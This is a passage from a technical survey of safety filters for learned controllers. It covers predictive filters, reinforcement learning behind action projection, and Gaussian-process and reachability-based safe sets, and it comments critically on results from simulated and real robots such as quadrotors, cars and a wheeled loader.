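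Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, address one cause of this. Some learned policies offer several manoeuvres with a probability for each, such as driving to one of four parking spaces. An ordinary filter takes the most likely manoeuvre and stays as close to it as possible, even if a wall blocks the way. Their filter looks for the trajectory most likely under the whole mixture of manoeuvres, among those that satisfy the constraints. If the most likely manoeuvre is blocked, the filter can choose another without a separate switching rule.

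They tested this in 100 simulated parking scenarios. In half of them, a wall blocked the manoeuvres that the policy initially preferred:

| Filter | Reached a space, planning 1 s ahead | Reached a space, planning 2 s ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely manoeuvre only | 0 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Each manoeuvre filtered separately, then the best chosen | 0 of 100 | 17 of 100 |
| Whole mixture | 98 of 100 | 99 of 100 |

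None of the filtered cars collided. With the longer horizon, the simplest filter succeeded in all 50 open scenarios but none of the 50 blocked ones, so the mixture's advantage was greatest when the learner's first choice was impossible.

To get this improvement, the method gives up the proof, because its plans do not have to end in a terminal set and it does not guarantee recursive feasibility. The paper also bounds how much the filter can reduce the reward, but the bound requires a finite Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the filtered policy departs from the original. This divergence is infinite when the filter outputs a single input and the original policy spreads its probability smoothly, so the bound does not apply then.

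### Computing time and the model

A predictive filter has to solve its optimisation before the next input is due. Published times vary by a factor of about 10,000:

| Filter | Tested on | Computing time | Time between steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-based barrier, Wabersich and colleagues | Real electric motor drive | 0.028 ms at worst | 0.15 ms |
| Learned barrier, Dallas and colleagues | Real car | About 3 ms | Not given |
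| Whole mixture, Jun and Joa | Simulated car, on a desktop computer | About 80 ms on average | 100 ms |
| Predictive filter with path term, Roullier and colleagues | Real wheeled loader | 280 ms between commands on average, 590 ms at worst | 250 ms |

The loader's figures include the wait for the next scheduled step, so they overstate the computing time. The 590 ms delay occurred as the machine was moving slowly towards its final position. At full speed, a delay that long would have exceeded what the stopping-distance calculation allows for. The motor drive is so fast because the designers solved its quadratic program in advance for every possible state, which is practical only for small problems.

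Dependence on the model is harder to overcome. Roullier and colleagues state that their proof holds only while the model's error stays within a margin, which they set to the largest error in recorded runs. The next run could produce a larger error, for example on wet ground or with a heavier load. The disturbance sets of Zanon and Gros have the same weakness.

The set-based barrier helps the system recover from a violation. If a disturbance pushes the state out of the safe set, an ordinary predictive filter may have no solution. Wabersich and colleagues define a larger set around the safe set, and their filter is guaranteed to bring the state back over time from anywhere in this larger set. This helps with isolated disturbances, but the model must still be sufficiently accurate in the larger set.

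### Learning the filter itself

If the model is the weak point, one response is to learn the filter without one. Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, keep the form of the predictive filter's optimisation but not its content. For a linear system, the filter's constraints on the planned inputs y have the form

Hy + W_b x + b ≥ 0

RL learns H, W_b and b by trial and error, whereas they normally follow from the model and the limits. The reward penalises violations of the limits and changes to the proposal, and adds a bonus when the filter leaves a proposal almost unchanged. To save time, the filter runs the solver for only about ten iterations rather than to convergence.

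All the tests were simulations. In the hardest cart-pole stabilisation test, applying noisy proposals without a filter violated the constraints in 85% of steps. An ordinary neural network trained as a filter reduced this to 9.6%, and the learned optimisation reduced it to zero. The learned optimisation also needed about 36 times fewer arithmetic operations per step than a model-based predictive filter, which failed in this test because its optimisation problem had no solution.

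That last comparison is weaker evidence against predictive filters than it appears. The noise was in the proposed actions, and no proposed action can make the filter's optimization problem infeasible if the filter has an exact model and an invariant terminal set. The cart's model was only a linear approximation, but the baseline also failed on a simpler system with linear dynamics. The baseline therefore probably lacked a suitable terminal set, or its model did not match the simulation. Yin and colleagues' version of the baseline also has no tube or stored backup plan.

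Zero violations in a simulation are not a proof, so the paper adds a certificate that engineers can compute after training. They choose a set of states {x : Gx ≤ c} and check that

G(Ax + Bu) ≤ c

for every x in the set and every possible proposal, where u is the filter's output. Checking each case separately is impossible. Instead, the certificate replaces the filter's optimisation with the equations that its solution must satisfy, and searches for the worst combination of state and proposal. This search is itself too hard to solve exactly in general, but a relaxation gives a bound on the safe side. It may fail to certify a safe filter, but it cannot certify a filter that breaks the condition.

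The certificate requires the matrices A and B, so the safety argument needs a model even if training does not. The condition also omits the disturbance w, so even a certified filter could fail in the running example. At x = 0.9, u = −0.08 is acceptable because the predicted next state without disturbances is exactly 1, but a disturbance of 0.1 would take it to 1.1.

The proof also assumes that the solver converges fully, so it does not cover a filter that stops after ten iterations. The search leaves out states where the learned constraints have no solution, and the condition does not check whether the machine can deliver the input u. The certificate applies only to linear dynamics, which excludes the real motion of the cart and pole. Yin and colleagues leave uncertain models and real machines to future work, and they report no computed certificate for any filter they tested.

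## Training a reinforcement learner behind a safety filter

A safety filter keeps the system within its limits whatever input the learned policy proposes, but it interferes with learning. RL improves a policy by comparing inputs with their results, and the filter often replaces the policy's proposed input with a different one. Whether the final policy performs worse depends on how the learning algorithm accounts for the filter and on how many inputs the filter rejects.

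### The nearest safe input and the best safe input

Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, show that projection, which replaces a learned input with the nearest safe one, preserves safety but in general not optimality. Suppose a machine has two inputs, and the expected total cost in some state is

Q(u₁, u₂) = 9(u₁ − u₂)² + (u₁ + u₂ − 2)²

The choice with the lowest loss is (1, 1), at 0. If safety requires u₁ ≤ 0, the nearest safe choice is (0, 1), with a loss of 10. The choice (0, 0.2) is also safe, and its loss is only 3.6 because this machine works best when its inputs are nearly equal.

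With a single input, projection can lose performance if the estimate of Q is wrong outside the safe range. At x = 0.9 in the running example, the safe inputs lie between −0.3 and −0.18. Suppose the best of them is −0.28. An algorithm that has only applied safe inputs has no data about unsafe ones, so its estimated cost may be lowest at +0.1. Projection then gives −0.18 instead of −0.28.

To correct Q-learning, the algorithm minimises Q over the safe inputs only. Gros and colleagues prove that this gives the best safe policy if the estimate of Q is correct for all safe states and inputs, even if it is wrong elsewhere. The algorithm must apply the same restriction when it calculates the future cost V(x⁺) for its updates. The robust MPC that Zanon and Gros tune with RL already does this, because its planner minimises Q subject to the constraints.

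To find the direction that lowers the total cost, policy-gradient methods multiply two derivatives: how the input responds to the parameters, and how the cost responds to the input. A filter adds a third derivative between them, which describes how the applied input responds to the proposal. For a deterministic policy π with parameters θ and a safe set with flat faces, the corrected gradient is

∇J = E[∇π · M · ∇A], with M = NNᵀ

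A is the advantage, the cost of an input compared with the cost the policy would normally incur. The columns of N are the directions in which the applied input can still move along the limits that block it. M therefore removes the part of the cost gradient that points across a limit.

Leaving out M can move the policy in the wrong direction. Suppose the policy for the two-input machine has a single parameter θ and proposes u₁ = u₂ = θ. At θ = 1, the filter changes the proposed (1, 1) to (0, 1), where the cost falls by 20 per unit of u₁ and rises by 16 per unit of u₂. Without M, the algorithm adds these to get a gradient of −4, so it raises θ. But the filter holds u₁ at zero, so only u₂ changes, and raising θ to 1.1 increases the cost from 10 to 11.7. With M, the gradient is 16, and the algorithm lowers θ until it reaches the best value, 0.2.

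Stochastic policies, which draw each input at random, need a different correction. If the policy at x = 0.9 draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, the filter changes about 96% of the proposals to exactly −0.18. The usual gradient formula requires an ordinary probability density, which the applied inputs then lack. Gros and colleagues prove that the algorithm can instead use the density of the original proposal with the advantage of the applied input.

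Both corrections also apply to filters based on robust MPC. For stochastic policies, any extra cost terms in the filter must not depend on the parameters being learned. The paper's only simulation illustrates this case, but the paper does not compare against an uncorrected gradient or report the number of violations. The simulation's safety margins cover noise of up to 0.1 but not the planning model's error, which can reach about 0.14 at the edge of the allowed region.

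### Different proposals, same result

The running example shows why learning can stall even with a correct gradient. At x = 0.9, without a disturbance, the filter has these effects:

| Proposed input | Applied input | Next state | Squared correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | −0.18 | 0.90 | 0.078 |
| 0 | −0.18 | 0.90 | 0.032 |
| −0.1 | −0.18 | 0.90 | 0.006 |
| −0.2 | −0.20 | 0.88 | 0 |
| −0.28 | −0.28 | 0.80 | 0 |

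The first three proposals lead to the same state and the same cost, so the gradient between them is zero. The limit blocks the only input, so N contains no directions and M is zero.

If the best next state is 0.8, the policy should propose −0.28. A deterministic policy that proposes 0 gets no indication from this state that a lower input would be better. The stochastic policy gets some, because about 4% of its proposals fall below −0.18. If the best safe input is −0.18, the missing indication does no harm at this state, because the filter already applies that input.

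Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this effect action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. They study how it affects actor-critic algorithms, which train two neural networks. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the value of states or inputs.

### The filter as part of the environment or of the policy

An engineer can connect the filter to such an algorithm in two ways. In the first, the filter is part of the environment. The algorithm treats the proposal as the input, and the filter affects learning only through the resulting states and rewards, so any standard RL algorithm works unchanged. In the second, the filter is the last layer of the policy. The critic evaluates the applied input, and the algorithm differentiates through the filter's optimisation to obtain the matrix M.

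Both designs have the same optimal value because a given proposal leads to the same applied input, next state and reward in either one, and every safe policy is available in both, since the filter leaves safe proposals unchanged. For some algorithms, such as A2C, the designs are completely equivalent. A2C uses a stochastic policy and a critic that depends only on the state, and Markgraf and colleagues prove that every update is then identical if both designs start from the same parameters.

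With deterministic policies, aliasing affects the two designs differently. When the filter is in the environment, an accurate critic gives the same value to all proposals that the filter maps to the same action, so its slope across them is zero. When the filter is in the policy, the critic can have a slope, but the filter's derivative across a limit is exactly zero and cancels it. At a corner where several limits meet, the derivative can be zero in every direction. The second problem is worse in practice, because a neural critic's errors may leave enough slope for learning to continue when the filter is in the environment.

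The usual remedy for the first design is to subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to a weight w times the squared correction. In the table above, this penalty falls as the proposal moves from +0.1 towards −0.18, which restores a slope. The critic also adds up future penalties, so the policy learns to avoid states where the filter would correct it later. But the penalty changes the goal of learning, which can do harm if the best operating point is close to a limit.

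In the second design, a reward penalty cannot help because the filter's derivative would cancel its gradient too. Earlier work instead adds the squared correction directly to the policy's training loss. This moves the proposed action to the limit of what the filter allows but no further, and it does not account for later corrections. Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic, trained to predict the total of all future corrections. This critic's gradient reaches the proposed action without passing through the filter.

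### Rewards and interventions on four tasks

Markgraf and colleagues tested the designs in simulation on a pendulum, a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, a robot navigating around three obstacles, and a building's battery and heat pump. They trained each version seven times with TD3, which learns a deterministic policy, and tried four values of w. The table gives the mean return, or total reward, for the best w. Values closer to zero are better.

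| Task | Filter in environment | With penalty | Filter in policy | With distance loss | With penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without remedies, putting the filter in the environment worked better on three of the four tasks, and some training runs with the filter in the policy never converged. With the better of its two remedies, the policy design matched or beat the environment design with a penalty. This comparison somewhat favours the remedies over the unmodified versions, since each remedy had four chances to do well. Results also varied widely between runs. The best mean on the navigation task was −26.1, with a standard deviation of 18. Differentiating through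 the filter made training about 3.5 to 12.5 times slower.

The number of interventions was a poor measure of success. On the quadrotor, a penalty with w = 2 reduced interventions from 194 to 46 per episode and improved the return. In the building, w = 1 eliminated interventions, but the return worsened from −16.1 to −23.1. In the navigation task, where good paths pass close to obstacles, w = 2 raised interventions from 84 to 97 and worsened the return to −48.1.

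For A2C, where the designs are equivalent, the choice of remedy could make a large difference. On the pendulum, A2C scored −177 unmodified, −24.6 with the best penalty and −7.1 with the distance loss.

These filters use safe sets that allow for bounded disturbances, so they should prevent every violation during training if their assumptions hold. Markgraf and colleagues report interventions but not a separate count of violations. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) also builds a differentiable filter, but from a learned safety critic. One version predicts the next state with a one-step model, and the other learns the safety of each input directly to reduce the effect of model errors. Both versions lack the robust guarantee of an invariant set because a learned critic can also be wrong.

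### Filtering during training or only at deployment

If the filter already runs during training, the policy can learn to work with it. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh et al., 2025) proves that this need not reduce performance in the long run. The theorem assumes a perfect filter, which passes every input that keeps the state in the largest possible safe set and replaces all others with safe ones. Because such a filter blocks only unsafe inputs, learning behind it is an ordinary RL problem whose best solution, run with the same filter, is the best safe policy. An algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this kind therefore also converges behind the filter.

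Real filters are usually stricter. At x = 0.9, the ten-step predictive filter with the small terminal set allows at most −0.29 instead of −0.18, so no amount of training lets a policy behind it hold the state at 0.9. The theorem requires the filter to stay the same over time and doesn't give a learning speed. Neural networks trained by gradient steps generally lack the convergence guarantee the theorem assumes, so aliasing can still stop their learning early.

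Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, compared policies trained with and without a predictive safety filter on a simulated miniature quadrotor flying a figure of eight. Some of the policies trained without the filter received a penalty for violations. Those trained with the filter received a penalty when it corrected their actions, and they started every episode from a state in which it could find a safe plan. The highest possible return was 250.

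| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Training steps with a violation | Time per training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 | 82.8% | 2.3 ms |
| No filter, best violation penalty | 210 | 222 | 67.0% | 2.8 ms |
| Filter, correction penalty of 1 | 214 | 31 | 0.22% | 11.6 ms |
| Filter, correction penalty of 10 | 211 | 211 | 0.22% | 13.5 ms |

Adding the filter only at deployment reduced the first policy's return by about 10%. Training behind the filter gave a return 7% higher than the first policy's filtered return, and reduced chattering by more than halving the rate at which the inputs changed. The advantage over training with the best violation penalty was only 2%, much less than the variation between tests. The policy trained with the smaller correction penalty had come to depend on the filter, and its return collapsed without it. The larger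 penalty prevented the collapse, but that policy still violated constraints when flown without the filter.

The filter greatly reduced violations during training but did not eliminate them, because it used soft constraints so that it could always return an input. With the filter on, the final evaluation had no violations.

Policies trained with the filter and safe starting states needed 2.5 times fewer steps to exceed a return of 200. But each step took about five times as long, so reaching that return in this fast simulator took roughly twice as much computing time. In a slower, more realistic simulator, the filter increased the time per step by about 14%. Needing fewer steps matters more on a real machine, where every step takes time and causes wear.

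Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also trained policies in the slower simulator, then flew them on a real quadrotor with the filter on. The best policy trained behind the filter scored 316 out of 375, compared with 264 for training with neither filter nor penalty and 312 for training with a violation penalty. Filtering again made violations rarer during simulated training, but they still occurred in 2.7% to 11.9% of steps. The filter's error bound in these experiments was 0.0515, although the largest recorded error was 0.1267. Zanon and Gros's safe-design constraint would have ruled out this bound.

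In their own experiments, Oh and colleagues tested two filters on a simulated wheeled robot that either drove to a goal between pillars or circled as fast as possible inside a square of walls. The first filter simulated each proposed action followed by a learned fallback policy, and accepted the action only if the robot could then reach a known safe state, such as a stop. It allowed no violations in five training runs on each task. The second filter, which relied on a learned estimate of whether a state was safe, allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred with two unfiltered algorithms.

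Final rewards with both filters matched or exceeded those of the unfiltered algorithms. Learning was clearly faster with the first filter on the circling task, where high speed often leads to a crash, but not on the other task. The count of zero covers only the task policy's training, because the fallback policy first had to learn in the simulator. The filter also made its predictions by simulation, so the result does not show how it would perform with a wrong model.

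### Preparing the safe inputs in advance

Solving a planning problem at every training step is slow, but a designer can do much of the computation beforehand. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Ideas from Model Predictive Control*, Schäfer, Rehrl and colleagues (2026) use an MPC model offline to compute which combinations of state and input are feasible. During training and deployment, the filter projects each input the learner proposes onto this set.

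Schäfer and colleagues report safe exploration and stable convergence on a real nonlinear test rig with one degree of freedom. The approach is best suited to small systems like this. A grid with 100 values per variable has a million combinations for two states and one input, but 10²⁶ for the Berkeley quadrotor's ten states and three inputs.

### Learning the model that the filter uses

The filters above need a model or a simulator from the start. *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (Gronauer, Haider and colleagues, 2024) instead uses five neural networks that learn from the system's own data. Each network predicts the next state and an ellipsoid of uncertainty around it. The filter plans one tube of predicted states per network and accepts an input only if all five tubes satisfy the constraints. The networks started with 8,000 samples from a simple,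 safe controller, which is less than three minutes of operation at 50 samples per second.

In simulations of a pendulum, a cart with a pole, a two-joint arm and a drone, this generally led to fewer violations during training than the other safe RL algorithms tested, but some still occurred. Adding a rough physical model with parameters wrong by 20% reduced violations by about another factor of ten. It eliminated them only for the pendulum, though the drone had almost none.

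The safety argument depends on the assumption that the networks' predictions capture what the real system does, which Gronauer and colleagues call very strong. Five networks trained on the same data can agree and still be wrong in states they have not encountered. The terminal set grows during operation, as in Wabersich and Zeilinger's linear filter, but their convexity argument does not carry over to neural network models. The filter failed to find a plan in up to 2% of steps on most tasks, and in about 39% in the worst case for the arm. After repeated failures, it switched to soft constraints.

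In *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026) argue that the physical models and Gaussian processes in most predictive filters make the filters hard to use on larger systems.

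## Safe regions computed from statistical models

Gaussian processes estimate a model's error separately for each state, so safety margins can shrink where the controller has data and stay wide where it has none. However, the safety guarantee holds only with a stated probability, and only if the statistical assumptions fit the machine. Frauenknecht and colleagues also consider Gaussian processes hard to use on larger systems.

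### Predictions with an error band

A Gaussian process estimates an unknown function g from noisy measurements. The designer chooses a kernel, a formula for how similar the function's values at two points should be. Most kernels make nearby points more similar than distant ones. From the kernel and the data, the Gaussian process calculates a prediction μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) at every point, which give the error band

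μ(x) ± βσ(x)

Suppose an engineer measures the model error at x = 0 in the running example and finds that it is exactly zero. A common kernel with a standard deviation of 0.05 and a length scale of 0.5 then gives σ = 0.01 at x = 0.1 and σ = 0.04 at x = 0.5. With β = 2, the band is ±0.02 at x = 0.1 and ±0.08 at x = 0.5. The band is valid if the true error function is as smooth as the kernel implies.

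Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, built an MPC controller on such bands. A longer paper by nearly the same group, *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (2019), adds RL and more experiments. They use a theorem that the band contains the true function everywhere with a probability of at least 1 − δ if

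β = B + 4λ√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))

Here λ describes the measurement noise, and γ is the most information the given number of measurements could provide about the function. The designer has to supply B, an upper limit on the function's norm, which measures the function's complexity relative to the kernel.

### A return path at every step

The controller of Koller and colleagues splits the system into a known model h and an unknown error g:

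x⁺ = h(x, u) + g(x, u)

The designer also provides a backup controller and a safe region from which it never violates a constraint. For a car, this could be a simple steering rule that works near the centre of the lane. (The 2018 version also required the system to stay inside the safe region once it had entered.)

The error band covers one step from a known state. After that step, the controller knows only that the state lies somewhere in a set, so the next prediction has to hold for every state in that set. Koller and colleagues use ellipsoids for these sets and compute each one from the last:

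1. Move the centre according to h plus the Gaussian process's prediction.
2. Stretch or shrink the ellipsoid according to the linearised model and a feedback rule that corrects deviations.
3. Add the error band at the centre, an allowance for the curvature of h, and an allowance for how much g can change between the centre and the edge.
4. Enclose the result in a new ellipsoid, because the sum of two ellipsoids is generally not an ellipsoid.

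In one dimension, the ellipsoids are intervals. If the slope of g in the running example is at most 0.05 and the feedback gain is −0.7, the half-width s of the interval grows according to

s⁺ = 0.5s + 0.05s + βσ(z)

where z is the planned state. Suppose the plan leads from 0.6, where data are sparse, through 0.4 to 0.2, and the bands at these states are 0.08, 0.05 and 0.03. The half-width is then 0.08 after one step, 0.094 after two and 0.082 after three. With the fixed disturbance bound of 0.1, it was 0.1, 0.15 and 0.175. The tube can now become narrower again as the plan returns to familiar states.

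Every ellipsoid must satisfy the constraints, and the last one must lie inside the safe region. Koller and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all constraints hold at every step of the run. They cannot prove that a new plan will exist at every step, so if the planner finds none, the controller falls back on the old plan and then on the backup controller, as a predictive safety filter does.

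### Two plans that share one input

The ellipsoids grow with the horizon, so a safety plan has to be short, but a good estimate of performance usually requires looking further ahead. Koller and colleagues give the example of a race car, where planning an emergency stop requires a shorter horizon than estimating how steering before a turn affects the speed after it.

Their controller therefore computes two plans in a single optimisation. The safety plan covers T steps and uses the ellipsoids, while the performance plan covers H steps and uses an ordinary approximation of the uncertainty, with no guarantee. The two plans only have to share their first input. In the Berkeley controller, both models share the whole input sequence, so the performance plan cannot extend beyond the steps that can be certified as safe.

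The optimisation considers both plans together, so it finds the best input that leaves a way back. A filter that picks the nearest safe input can miss this input. In an example from the paper, such a filter keeps the system in place forever, although a better safe state is one step away.

The first experiments tested exploration on a simulated inverted pendulum, starting from 25 measurements in the safe region. With a horizon of T = 1, the controller could go only one step outside this region and soon learned little more. It gathered the most information with T = 4. With T = 5, the uncertainty at the end of the plan was so large that the controller became too cautious. Adding a performance plan improved exploration for every horizon except T = 1.

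In the second task, a cart had to move a balanced pole from −2 to 2.6 along a rail that ended at 3, without dropping the pole. Koller and colleagues compared their controller, with T = 2, to one that had no safety plan and enforced the limits only approximately. Each setting had eight episodes, repeated six times:

| Steps in the performance plan | Failures without safety plan | Final cost without safety plan | Failures with safety plan | Final cost with safety plan |
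|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.5% | 282 | 0% | Over 1,000 |
| 10 | 10.4% | 164 | 0% | 661 |
| 15 | 18.7% | 153 | 0% | 163 |

With the longest performance plan, the safe controller's cost was only 7% higher than the unsafe controller's, excluding failed runs. With shorter plans, the safe controller avoided failures but performed the task badly. The unsafe controller seemed to fail with 5 steps because it did not look far enough ahead, and with 15 because it often found no solution and had no fallback.

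These results support the design more than the theorem. Koller and colleagues set β to 2 because the theoretical value can be very conservative, so the probability stated in the theorem does not apply. They also designed the backup controller using the true equations of the simulated system, which an engineer would not have for an unknown machine. Even if the 48 runs were independent, seeing no failures would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%.

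### Safety as a game against the disturbance

*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) uses learned error bands to compute the whole safe set instead of a single return path. Claire Tomlin co-authored both this paper and the Berkeley learning-based MPC, which the paper criticises for keeping its safety model fixed. A fixed model limits exploration at best and may fail to protect the real system at worst.

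Hamilton–Jacobi reachability treats safety as a game between the controller, which acts to keep the system within its limits, and the disturbance, which acts to push it across them. Let l(x) be the distance from state x to the nearest limit, negative if the state has crossed it. The value V(x) is the smallest distance that will ever occur if both play optimally from x. The safe set contains all states with V(x) ≥ 0.

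Suppose full thrust slows a falling quadrotor at 5 m/s², and unknown forces can change this by up to 1.5 m/s², so in the worst case it brakes at 3.5 m/s². If it is 1 m above the floor and falling at 2 m/s, it needs 2²/(2 × 3.5) = 0.57 m to stop. It then stops 0.43 m above the floor, so V is 0.43 m. At the same height and a speed of about 2.65 m/s, V is zero, and only immediate full thrust can prevent a crash.

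For more complicated systems, a computer finds V on a grid of states by solving

min{l − V, ∂V/∂t + max_u min_d ∇V · f(x, u, d)} = 0

where f gives the rate of change of the state and d is the disturbance. The calculation starts with V = l and works backwards in time until V stops changing. The first term keeps V from exceeding the present distance to the limit. The second updates V for the best input against the worst disturbance.

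The learner can apply any input while V is positive. When V reaches zero, a safety policy takes over and applies the input that raises V fastest in the worst case. Applying the safe input nearest to the learner's choice would interfere less, but Fisac and colleagues prefer the strongest correction because the model may be wrong.

A Gaussian process models the difference between measured and predicted accelerations as a function of the state. The reachability calculation uses the Gaussian process's 95% band as the disturbance bound at each grid point. The 95% probability applies to each point separately, so it is not a guarantee for the whole safe set.

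### Checking the model during flight

Recomputing the safe set can take seconds or minutes. In the meantime, new data may show that the band was wrong, so Fisac and colleagues check the band continuously. If a check fails, the safety policy takes over earlier, while V is still positive, but the safe set stays the same.

The state changes continuously, so V must pass through every value between 0.43 and zero before it reaches zero. If the disturbance bound is correct at all states where V equals 0.2, for example, the safety policy can keep V from falling below 0.2, even if the bound is wrong elsewhere. The stronger version of the check estimates the probability that, for at least one value between the current V and zero, the bound is correct at all states with that value. If this probability falls to a chosen threshold, the safety policy takes over, which gives a lower limit on the probability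 of staying safe forever. The calculation is slow, and the available numerical methods could handle only about 25 sample points at a time.

The simpler version considers only the current state. Suppose the band there was ±1 m/s² and contained the true disturbance with 95% probability, and new measurements then move the predicted disturbance from 0 to 0.8 m/s². If the standard deviation stays the same, the probability that the old band contains the true disturbance falls to 65%. With a threshold of 80%, the safety policy would take over. This version guarantees only that, with at least the calculated probability, V will not fall at the current state.

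Fisac and colleagues tested their method on real quadrotors that learned vertical flight in a room 2.8 m high. In one flight, the learner started in mid-air with all its parameters at zero, so it immediately let the quadrotor fall. The safety policy applied full thrust and stopped the quadrotor just above the floor. For the next few seconds, control switched rapidly between the learner and the safety policy, which slowed learning because the data contained little information about the learner's own policy. After about 40 seconds the learner could climb by itself, and after 60 seconds it roughly followed a path that alternated between heights of 1.5 m and 0.1 m. This flight used a fixed disturbance bound of ±1.5 m/s², without the Gaussian process or the online check.

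Another flight started with the same bound but updated it. After 10 seconds of data, a new Gaussian process gave a much larger safe set, which was too permissive. The measured disturbances repeatedly approached the edge of the new band, and the check kept the quadrotor away from the ground. A model based on 20 seconds of data then gave a safe set between the first two in size, and the check did not have to intervene again.

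In the last test, the researchers switched on a floor fan that blew at a lighter quadrotor. Without the check, the quadrotor hit the ground several times. With the check, the safety policy detected the discrepancy and avoided the affected region for the rest of the flight.

The fan test is good evidence that the check can prevent crashes when conditions change unexpectedly. However, all the flights used the simpler check, so the stronger probabilistic guarantee did not apply. There were also too few flights to establish a failure rate. The safety calculation had only two states, height and vertical speed, while another controller kept the quadrotor level.

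### When the kernel is wrong

The main weakness of both designs is that the error band depends on choices that the data may not support. In the earlier example, the measured error at x = 0 was zero. A kernel with a length scale of 2 instead of 0.5 fits this measurement equally well, but it gives a band of ±0.025 at x = 0.5 instead of ±0.08. If the true growth factor is 1.3 instead of 1.2, the error at that point is 0.05, which is within the wider band but outside the narrower one, so the guarantee fails with the longer length scale.

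More data help to choose the length scale but cannot confirm B, because the function could have a narrow spike between two measurements. This is another form of the limit Zanon and Gros describe for finite datasets. Allowing for how much g can change across an ellipsoid raises the same problem, because it requires a bound on the slope of an unknown function.

A surprising measurement does not necessarily widen the band either. With fixed kernel settings, σ depends on where the measurements were made but not on their values, so a surprise shifts only the prediction. Fisac and colleagues therefore refit the settings whenever they recompute the safe set. But refitting can also make the band too narrow. In their second flight, settings fitted to 10 seconds of data produced the overly permissive safe set.

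The online check can detect a wrong band from any cause, including a bad kernel, but only after the machine has measured the discrepancy. The fan's effect grew gradually as the quadrotor approached the floor, which left time to react. A force that appeared suddenly just above the floor might leave too little time.

A second error bound in the 2019 paper by Koller and colleagues removes the need to guess the slope of g separately. The bound is based on a linearisation of the Gaussian process's prediction and uses the slopes of μ and σ, which a computer can calculate because both functions are known. It still requires a valid β, and therefore a valid kernel and B.

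A fixed disturbance set is also an assumption, but an engineer can more easily judge whether unknown forces might cause accelerations above 1.5 m/s² than whether a function's norm exceeds B. Starting from a generous physical bound, as Fisac and colleagues did, and shrinking it only after enough data have accumulated seems safer than relying on the kernel from the beginning.

### Neural networks that detect their own uncertainty

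Gaussian processes become slow with large datasets. Koller and colleagues limited theirs to 150 measurements. Gronauer and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process in a predictive safety filter with an ensemble of neural networks. Frauenknecht and colleagues did the same, but also limited how uncertain the networks' predictions may be along the plan.

Each network predicts the next state and the size of the random noise. The networks' disagreement about the next state indicates a lack of data. The filter calculates, averaged over the state variables,

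noise variance / (noise variance + disagreement variance)

and accepts a plan only if this ratio stays above a threshold. If the noise variance is four times the disagreement variance, for example, the ratio is 0.8. The filter therefore cannot choose a plan that looks safe only because the networks are guessing.

Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that their ellipsoids contain every state the real system could reach. The proof assumes that wherever the ratio is high enough, the networks' average prediction has negligible error and the networks do not underestimate the noise. It also requires bounds on the noise and on how quickly the dynamics change. In a test on a simulated cart and pole, where these bounds were known, the ellipsoids contained all 100,000 simulated trajectories.

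During learning, they tested a simpler filter that used a less rigorous uncertainty calculation, had no feedback to correct errors and relaxed its constraints when it found no solution. They acknowledge that these changes break the formal guarantees. In simulations of a pendulum, a cart with a pole and a drone with 12 states, this filter led to fewer violations during training than Gronauer and colleagues' filter, especially on the cart and the drone. Final performance was about the same as without a filter. They did not test the filter covered by the proof during learning, and the full optimisation converges too slowly for real-time use.

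As in Gronauer and colleagues' filter, the networks can agree and still be wrong, and then the ratio is high where the proof requires it to be low.

### Learning the safe set and the dynamics together

In all these methods, the designer knows the limits. *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) assumes that both the dynamics and the safe set are unknown. A sensor labels nearby states as safe or unsafe, for example by using laser distance measurements to find obstacles. An ensemble of networks learns the dynamics, and another network learns a barrier function h from these labels.

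At each planned step, the MPC problem requires

h(predicted next state) ≥ 0.95h(x) + spread of the prediction

The network's design prevents h from changing faster than the state, so adding the spread covers the average effect of random variation. If h is 0.40 now and the spread is 0.01, the predicted next value must be at least 0.39. If the planner repeatedly finds no acceptable inputs, it ignores the task and tries to increase the safety margin.

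Kaypak and colleagues prove an upper limit on the probability of leaving the safe set within a fixed number of steps. The limit applies to the real system only if the learned safe set lies inside the true one and each step satisfies the condition above with enough margin to cover the model's errors. If the predicted state could be wrong by 0.02 and the predicted spread could be 0.01 too small, the margin must be at least 0.03. Training encourages such a margin on the recorded data but does not guarantee it elsewhere.

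The bound is also useful only over short periods. In one run with a simulated car, an earlier version of the bound stayed close to 100%. The new one was close to zero when it covered 25 steps (half a second) of a 1,000-step episode, but it rose near obstacles when it covered 40 or 50. One reason is that the calculation multiplies the current safety margin by 0.95 for every step, which leaves 28% of it after 25 steps and 8% after 50. These calculations used the true distribution of the disturbances, which the controller would not have.

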